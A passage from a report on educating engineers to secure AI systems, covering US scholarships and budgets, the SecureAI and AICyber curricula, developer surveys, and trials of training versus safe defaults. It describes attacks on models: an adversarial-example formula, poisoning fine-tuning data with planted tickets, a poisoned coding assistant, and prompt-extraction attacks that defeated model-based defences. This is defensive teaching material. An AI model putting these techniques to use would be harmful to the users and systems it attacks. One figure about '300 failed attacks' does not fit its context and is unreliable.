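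Some scholars feared debts of more than $100,000. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which helps run the programme, responded by planning a "mass deferment" of the deadline, according to CyberScoop's *OPM plans to give CyberCorps members more time to find jobs*. When MeriTalk reported on the deferral, no scholar had yet had to start repaying.

NSF gives a placement rate of 95.3%, but this covers graduates since the programme began, so one bad year would barely change it. If 150 people in a recent class found no qualifying job, the rate would fall by less than three percentage points.

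The programme's budget has also shrunk as its subject has grown. These figures, in millions of dollars, are from CGS's *FY2027 Budget and Appropriations Table* (2026), published by the Council of Graduate Schools:

| | 2025, enacted | 2026, enacted | 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholarships for service | 72.1 | 60 | 21.7 |
| All of NSF's STEM education directorate | 1,197 | 938.3 | 427.7 |

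At the two universities' costs per scholar, $21.7 million would pay for 125 to 200 people, but only if none of it went to existing grants. Congress may well provide more than the administration requested. For 2026, the administration sought to cut the STEM education account by about 75%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*, but Congress cut it by about 22%. The 2027 request would cut the account by 54%, according to the American Institute of Physics.

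Teaching for younger students has also suffered. NSF and the NSA ran summer cybersecurity camps called GenCyber. About 1,900 school pupils and teachers attended in 2024, but the camps did not run in 2025.

### A shared curriculum for securing AI

The NSA designates colleges that teach cybersecurity well as National Centers of Academic Excellence. NSF and the NSA have since developed two AI curricula for these centres, which Kaza, Taylor and colleagues describe in *CyberAI*. SecureAI covers protecting AI systems throughout their lives, and AICyber covers using AI in ordinary security work. Twelve experts from nine institutions drafted the curricula in under five months, using AI assistants to help word the learning outcomes. More than 200 people contributed.

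Each curriculum consists of knowledge units, which are sets of topics and learning outcomes that a college fits into its own courses. The table follows the July 2026 version in NIST's slides from a public webinar, *Shaping the Future of the Cyber Workforce in the Age of AI* (2026).

| Stage | SecureAI | AICyber |
|---|---|---|
| Security foundations | Cybersecurity fundamentals; IT systems; basic scripting and programming | The same |
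| AI foundations | AI governance, law and ethics; AI fundamentals; machine-learning fundamentals; mathematics | The same |
| Core | Computer science foundations; advanced mathematics for AI; securing the AI lifecycle; machine-learning algorithms; deep learning; adversarial learning | Basic networking; network defence; AI for security assessment |
| One option from two | Model selection and evaluation, or managing the risks of AI | Defensive or offensive uses of AI |

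SecureAI therefore has 14 units and AICyber has 11. SecureAI also demands more mathematics, for a practical reason. During training, a computer works out how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error. An attacker who has the weights can do the same calculation for the input. To make an image classifier misread a photograph of a road sign, for example, the attacker can compute

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

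where x is the original photograph, L is the model's error, ∇ₓL shows how the error changes with each pixel, and ε is a small number. Every pixel moves slightly in whichever direction increases the error, and the altered photograph x′ may look unchanged to a person. A student without the mathematics could run a program that does this, but would struggle to explain why a defence against it had failed.

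Colleges design their own laboratory work and examinations. To have a programme approved, they submit a map of the units, course syllabuses with lab exercises, and samples of students' work. A hypothetical lab could use data like the retailer's. One group of students plants a false returns rule in made-up support tickets and fine-tunes a small model on them. Another group gets the model, the tickets and the training records, and has to find the cause of the model's false answers. Half the marks are for identifying the planted tickets and half for explaining what the group's tests cannot rule out. Students need to understand both model training and data provenance to do well.

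Colleges can also adopt complete courses. ACTION, a research institute with staff from several universities, is using NSF money to develop six ten-week courses that can be shortened. One covers the robustness of AI to adversarial manipulation, and another applies machine learning to cybersecurity. Teachers can download modules on AI security, privacy, ethics and governance from CLARK, an online library of teaching material.

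### Why few colleges teach both fields

Sixteen institutions took part in a pilot between March and June 2025, twelve applying for AICyber and four for SecureAI. By July 2026, twelve institutions had approved programmes, ten in AICyber and three in SecureAI, with Old Dominion University approved for both.

The imbalance probably has more to do with what colleges already teach than with demand. NIST's slides mark two of AICyber's three core units, on networking and network defence, as close to what the NSA already expects of its cyber-defence centres. A college with such a centre might need only one new core unit for AICyber but as many as six for SecureAI. The approval rules add to the imbalance because applicants must already hold an NSA designation in cyber defence or cyber operations, which excludes colleges that have a strong machine-learning department but no designation.

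Even a willing college has limited room in a degree, so every course on deep learning displaces another, perhaps networking or digital forensics, and graduates may end up with a shallow knowledge of both fields. NSF's rule of four courses in one subject and two in the other is a reasonable compromise. It produces a specialist who can talk to colleagues in the other field, which is what a company with separate security and machine-learning teams needs. It is less useful to a team like the retailer's, where one engineer has to do both jobs.

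Teachers are scarce too. Kaza and colleagues say that few academics know both AI and cybersecurity, and that colleges with little money may be unable to offer labs on deep learning or attacks on models. At an NSF workshop in March 2025, 18 academics and administrators discussed how to expand AI teaching and noted that colleges compete with each other and with private companies for AI staff.

NSF's response includes retraining colleges' existing security lecturers. It funded a summer institute at George Washington University, planned for June and July 2026, where lecturers would work with language models and tools for attacking models, then leave with a teaching module ready for the autumn. Retraining is much quicker than hiring, and one module is a realistic goal for a summer. The institute will not prepare someone who has never trained a model to supervise research on backdoors, so colleges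 may still need lecturers from two departments to share a course.

The material also goes out of date quickly. Every five years, colleges have to show that their courses match the units, but OWASP has replaced its list of risks for language-model applications twice since 2023. Revision of the units in the CyberAI curricula began within a year of the pilot, using comments from NSA specialists and the pilot colleges. Teachers will need to update examples and labs more often than every five years.

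### Comparing what governments can do

Setting standards costs relatively little, and one standard can influence many others. NIST, for example, used the CyberAI project as a source for the AI security part of the NICE Framework. Kaza and colleagues cite two standards for security teaching from outside the United States, the British Cyber Security Body of Knowledge and a European minimum curriculum, but say that AI education has had no comparable set of units tied to jobs. The US Defense Department's framework has 54 work roles, 11 of them in data and AI, yet colleges have had little guidance on how to teach for them. A standard is of little use until someone builds a course on it, and only twelve colleges have been approved so far.

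Scholarships have the best-documented reach, since NSF counts its scholars and tracks them into jobs. They are also expensive, and a hiring freeze can undo much of the benefit. So far, only Old Dominion and West Florida are among both the 14 institutions with scholarship awards and the 12 with approved SecureAI programmes. NSF accepts other evidence of a strong programme, so an AI scholarship does not guarantee a SecureAI education.

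Free material could reach far more people per dollar, including those who have jobs and cannot go back to college, but a download does not show whether anyone learned from it. Governments could get more from free modules by publishing them with exercises and answers that only teachers can see.

Governments that made training a condition of contracts would reach companies that never apply for grants. NSF already sets a similar condition by funding scholarships only at colleges that offer a minimum number of courses. A public buyer could ask suppliers to meet ETSI's training requirements. Those requirements don't specify a level of skill, so the buyer should also ask for evidence that the supplier's engineers can perform particular tasks, such as tracing a set of weights to its training data.

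The retailer can benefit from these programmes without taking part in them. Its machine-learning engineers could use the list of SecureAI units to find gaps in their knowledge. If it later considers hiring a graduate with "AI and cybersecurity" on a CV, it should ask whether the degree taught how to secure AI systems or how to use AI for security. A graduate trained mainly to use AI for network defence may never have checked a model file or a training set.

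## Measuring whether the training works

A certificate or a degree title is weak evidence that an engineer will notice a poisoned dataset. Observing what engineers do before and after training would be better evidence. Researchers have recently asked many developers about their security habits, but few have tested whether training changes those habits.

### What practitioners know and do

Developers of AI systems now seem to know about many of the risks, but they act on them unevenly. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 16 practitioners and surveyed 86 about building software on models that others have trained, as the retailer does. Participants were generally well aware of possible failures, but their practices were often inadequate in the early stages, when teams prepare a project and choose a model. The researchers attributed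 much of the variation to a lack of concrete guidelines. The study covered AI failures of all kinds, including false and biased answers, so it does not show that most developers understand data poisoning.

*The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) gives some reasons for the gap, based on interviews with 35 IBM developers who had all tried to reduce the risks of agents they were building. Twenty-two said that controls raised engineering costs. Fifteen had limited ownership of the risks, because another team had built the component or they saw the risk as someone else's job. Only nine described agents as too new for their organisations to have established practices or expertise. Training can help with missing expertise, but it does not give developers more time or more authority over another team's code.

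The developers also used some controls more than others. Fourteen checked an agent's actions, some by using another model as the judge, while nine restricted the data or tools an agent could reach. These figures count what people mentioned in an hour-long interview, so some of the others may have restricted access without saying so. IBM also has an AI ethics board and its own governance software, which a small retailer would not have.

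Earlier studies found less awareness. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of them. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations and found that most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their systems. In 2021, Boenisch and colleagues reported low awareness among 72 participants, who put functionality ahead of security in their work. For a 2023 paper whose title quotes the line "Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy", Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 people and identified lack of exposure to attacks on machine learning, and to the related tools, as a key obstacle.

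Awareness has probably risen since then, helped by the publicity around chatbots and prompt injection. But the studies asked different people different questions, so their results can't be used to measure the change. The preference for functionality has lasted. Lee's developers prioritized risks that threatened their product's performance, its adoption or the business, and ten said that reducing risks competed with other business priorities.

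Kakkad and colleagues also ran their own survey of 12 professionals, recruited through a 2023 conference and a university's alumni network. Five had encountered a security problem in a machine-learning project. The researchers report that people with a background in security were more concerned about attacks, which would be encouraging for anyone who teaches the subject. However, as printed in the paper, the question used to measure concern was whether machine learning is "essential in today's computer ecosystem", and agreeing with that does not show concern about attacks.

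In ISC2's 2025 workforce survey, cited in NIST's webinar slides, 41% of security staff said their team needed AI skills, more than named any other subject. Some may have meant skill in using AI tools, so the figure does not measure how many staff can secure an AI system.

### Evaluations of teaching

The most informative classroom study is about programmers who use a coding assistant, not people who build AI systems. In *Aware but Unprepared*, Park, Park and colleagues (2025) secretly poisoned a coding assistant and gave it to 61 students in an undergraduate security class. The first task was to write an encryption function, for which the assistant suggested ECB, a method that encrypts identical blocks of data identically and so reveals patterns in the data. The second was to run system commands, for which the assistant suggested a setting that can let an attacker add commands of their own.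 The instructions did not mention security, and students could change or reject anything the assistant wrote.

In the first task, 58 of the 61 participants submitted the insecure code, and in the second, 60 did. Yet 51 had completed security coursework, and 31 had said beforehand that they distrusted the security of AI-generated code. Of those 31, 28 submitted the insecure encryption. Two of the three who avoided it had asked the assistant for a secure method by name, and the third replaced the assistant's suggestion.

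This shows that what people learn in one setting may not come to mind in another. It does not prove that the coursework was useless, because there was no comparable group without it.

The researchers then sent each student a report explaining the flaws in their code and asked again about trust. Among the 21 students whose answers could be matched, the number expressing distrust rose from 10 to 15. The p-value was 0.033 on a one-sided test, which the researchers say they had planned. A two-sided test would give about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The students also answered just after learning that the researchers had deceived them, when distrust was a natural response. Park and colleagues did not set another programming task, so they could not tell whether anyone's code improved. More distrust may do little to stop students accepting bad code, since nearly all those who distrusted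 the assistant at the start had accepted it anyway.

Contests have been tested on fewer people. Kakkad and colleagues paid 15 students, who had answered a call for security or contest enthusiasts, to try two 15-minute capture-the-flag challenges. Twelve solved the first, in which they fed sentences to a model until it classified products confidently. None solved the second, the only one that involved an attack, in which they had to poison a bakery chatbot's training data so that it would misclassify a cookie. Even so, the students came away with a higher opinion of contests as a way to learn about machine learning, and more of them saw a connection between machine learning and security. The study had no comparison group and did not test what the students had learned.

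The US programme to approve college courses has not produced this kind of evidence either. Kaza and colleagues used the pilot colleges' results to adjust the curriculum and the approval process, but they report no measured gains in students' skill.

Teaching in ordinary computer security has a longer record, though Kakkad's review draws mainly on students' opinions. Students in one university course built around challenges found the work hard, but most said they had learned something new. Training in secure coding should carry over to the parts of an AI system that are ordinary code, such as the retailer's refund tool, but it may not carry over to training data or weights. A programmer can confirm that a missing permission check is back in place, but a false returns rule may appear in 3% of a model's answers, so the engineer has to know how many times to query the model to check for it.

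### Four ways to measure success

Satisfaction is the easiest result to collect, because participants can fill in a form in five minutes and nobody has to grade the answers. The form can reveal a dull session or a broken lab, but high ratings don't show that people learned anything.

Test scores take more work than satisfaction ratings, because someone has to write the questions and keep them up to date. Unlike the ratings, they show whether people remember what they were taught, but people who remember it may still be unable to apply it. One participant interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of how coding assistants affect developers' security awareness, knew that SQL injection existed and could probably have answered a multiple-choice question about it, but said, "I wouldn't know how to test for it".

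Performance on a realistic task is a closer measure of how engineers do the job. The test is whether an engineer can find a flaw planted in a model package or a set of tickets. Preparing the material takes a specialist hours or days, and each task can be used only once per person. Engineers also know they are being tested, so they look harder than they would in their normal work. Park's students did not know they were being tested, which is why their results are so useful.

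Faults in released systems are what the employer actually cares about, and they are the hardest to interpret. They are rare in a small company and depend on chance. Suppose the retailer averages two serious faults a year, arising independently, and its training has no effect at all. The chance that it will have one fault or none next year is

e⁻² × (1 + 2) ≈ 0.41

or 41%. A manager who saw the number fall from two to one would be tempted to credit the training. The number can also rise after good training, because staff start to recognise and report faults they used to miss. A company with hundreds of teams could average out some of this chance, but the retailer would need many years of records.

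### What one trial could show

The following trial is invented. A large company assigns 120 engineers by lot, 60 to a day of training and 60 to none. A week later, each engineer examines a model package in which someone has altered the chat template. In the trained group, 36 (60%) find the alteration, compared with 24 (40%) in the other group. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of

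√(0.6 × 0.4 / 60 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 60) ≈ 0.089

or 8.9 points. The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives roughly 2 to 38 points.

A lottery decided who was trained, so the difference is unlikely to come from keener engineers choosing the course. The interval excludes zero, so the training probably helped, but how much it helped is far less certain. If the effect is 20 points, the company trains five engineers for each extra one who finds the flaw. That number is about three at the top of the interval and about 40 at the bottom, a difference that could decide whether the course is worth buying.

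A smaller trial would be even less conclusive. With 60 people in each group and a true effect of 20 points, about four in ten trials would produce an interval that included zero.

The trial also doesn't measure false alarms. If trained engineers rejected 50% of harmless packages and untrained ones rejected 30%, the course might have made people more suspicious without making them better at telling harmless packages from harmful ones. Like the retailer's role exercises, the trial should include harmless packages.

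The result applies to one kind of flaw, a week after the course, among people who had been told to look. It doesn't show whether engineers would notice poisoned tickets, whether the training will still work next year, or whether an engineer adding a model to the registry an hour before a deadline would check it. It also doesn't show that the company's products have fewer faults, since an automatic check might have caught the altered template anyway.

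Comparing training with no training also leaves out other things the company could have done, such as adding a second reviewer. If two untrained engineers examine each package independently, the chance that both miss the flaw is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so together they find it 64% of the time, slightly more often than one trained engineer. They would do worse than this if they tended to miss the same flaws.

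### Training first or safe defaults first

Some people would rather spend the training money on safe defaults and automatic checks. A safe default is a setting that protects people who do nothing, such as a loader that refuses to run code from a model repository. Park's results support this view. Nearly everyone accepted insecure code, and security courses had not prevented it, but an assistant that never suggested ECB would have protected them all.

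Further support comes from *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), an experiment on 400 web applications written by two AI coding tools. Adding one fixed paragraph of security requirements to the prompt cut reported security findings by about a third with both tools. A company can put that paragraph in a template, and programmers benefit without learning anything. But about two-thirds of the findings remained, and the paper also recommends auditing whatever the tools install.

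*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to protect secrets in system prompts against an automated attacker that adapted its methods over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for verifying such defences, so an independent replication would be welcome. The result still agrees with the advice to enforce limits outside the model.

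Those who put training first reply that people misjudge defaults they don't understand. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports a survey of people reached through social media and direct contacts, 53 of whom had experience loading or sharing models. These 53 looked at code for loading a model in Keras, a machine-learning library. When a setting called "safe mode" was off, 44 of them (83%) worried that the model might run hostile code, but only eight (15%) did when it was on.

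The same researchers had found ways to bypass safe mode. For one older file format, Keras ignored the setting without a warning. The library's maintainers have since fixed that flaw, but Google's security team told the researchers not to rely on safe mode for that level of protection. Most respondents had therefore stopped worrying about a risk that still existed.

Knowledge of security may have helped some of them. Four of the nine respondents who named cybersecurity as their main field still worried, compared with four of the other 44. These numbers are tiny, and people who choose security as a career may be more suspicious to begin with.

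Another argument for training is that someone has to choose the defaults. Wheeler says in OpenSSF's podcast that most security problems have well-known solutions that developers have not heard of. A filter like the one in Deep's experiment stops a secret from leaking, but a trained developer would not have put the secret in the system prompt. Two of the three students who avoided ECB did so because they knew what to ask for. No vendor's default can contain the retailer's returns policy, so somebody on the team has to recognise that a model can learn the wrong policy from tickets.

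The usual answer is to have a few experts choose defaults for everyone. This works well for loaders, libraries and coding assistants, which thousands of teams use in the same way, but less well inside a single product, where the experts are the product's own developers.

Wheeler is right in principle to object to choosing between education and tools, but this does not help a company decide what to pay for first. None of these studies compares training with defaults at equal cost. The evidence for defaults is somewhat stronger, because the experiments measured code or leaks, whereas the studies of teaching mostly measured opinions. The retailer should start with a check wherever it can state the rule exactly, as with unsigned weights or a refund over £100. It should save training time for decisions that need judgement, including whether a check still does what its name suggests.

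### A plan the retailer could afford

The fictional retailer could not repeat the trial with its own staff. Suppose it trained four of the eight, and three of those four found a planted flaw, compared with one of the untrained four. If training made no difference, a result at least that favourable would still occur by chance about 24% of the time. The eight also do different jobs, so the two groups would never be alike.

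It can instead look for particular weaknesses and fix them. The plan below builds on the role exercises in its syllabus and uses invented figures.

| Measure | When | What happens | Extra staff time a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback form | After each of two training sessions | Three questions, one of which asks what people will do differently | About 1 hour |
| Role exercise | Before training and six months later, as well as straight after it | The outside specialist marks new material of similar difficulty each time | 16 hours |
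| Planted faults | Six times a year, unannounced, mixed with six harmless lookalikes | An altered template, a batch of tickets with false refunds or a similar item arrives through the normal channel | 4 hours |
| Fault log | Once a month | The tester records where each real fault arose, who or what caught it, and whether that was before release | 6 hours |

The total is about 27 hours, or three and a half working days, plus perhaps two days for the specialist. That is reasonable compared with the 16 person-days the retailer plans for first-year training.

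The team needs an exercise before training because a high score afterwards proves little if people could already do the task. The specialist should prepare two versions. Half the team should do one version before training and the other version afterwards, and the other half should do them in the opposite order, so that an easier second version isn't mistaken for progress. The exercise after six months shows what people have forgotten.

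Planted faults come closest to the conditions of Park's study because nobody has told the engineer to look for anything. The team should agree to them in advance, without knowing the dates, and managers should not use the results in pay reviews. The specialist loads a sealed list of the planted files' hashes into the operations engineer's deployment program, which blocks the release of any matching file, so a planted fault that everyone misses cannot reach a customer.

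Six planted faults are too few to estimate a success rate reliably. Even if the team found all six, the calculation for the 300 failed attacks would put the 95% upper bound on its miss rate at 39%. The retailer should study each miss instead. If an engineer passed the role exercise but missed a similar planted fault, more teaching is unlikely to help, because the engineer had the skill and did not use it. An automatic check, a second reviewer or a less hurried schedule would be better. If the engineer also failed the exercise, training is the sensible first step.

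After a year, the product manager can also use the fault log to test the budget, by counting how many faults people caught and how many the automatic checks caught, then looking at the ones both missed. If most of those broke a rule that a few lines of code could enforce, next year's money should go to writing that code.
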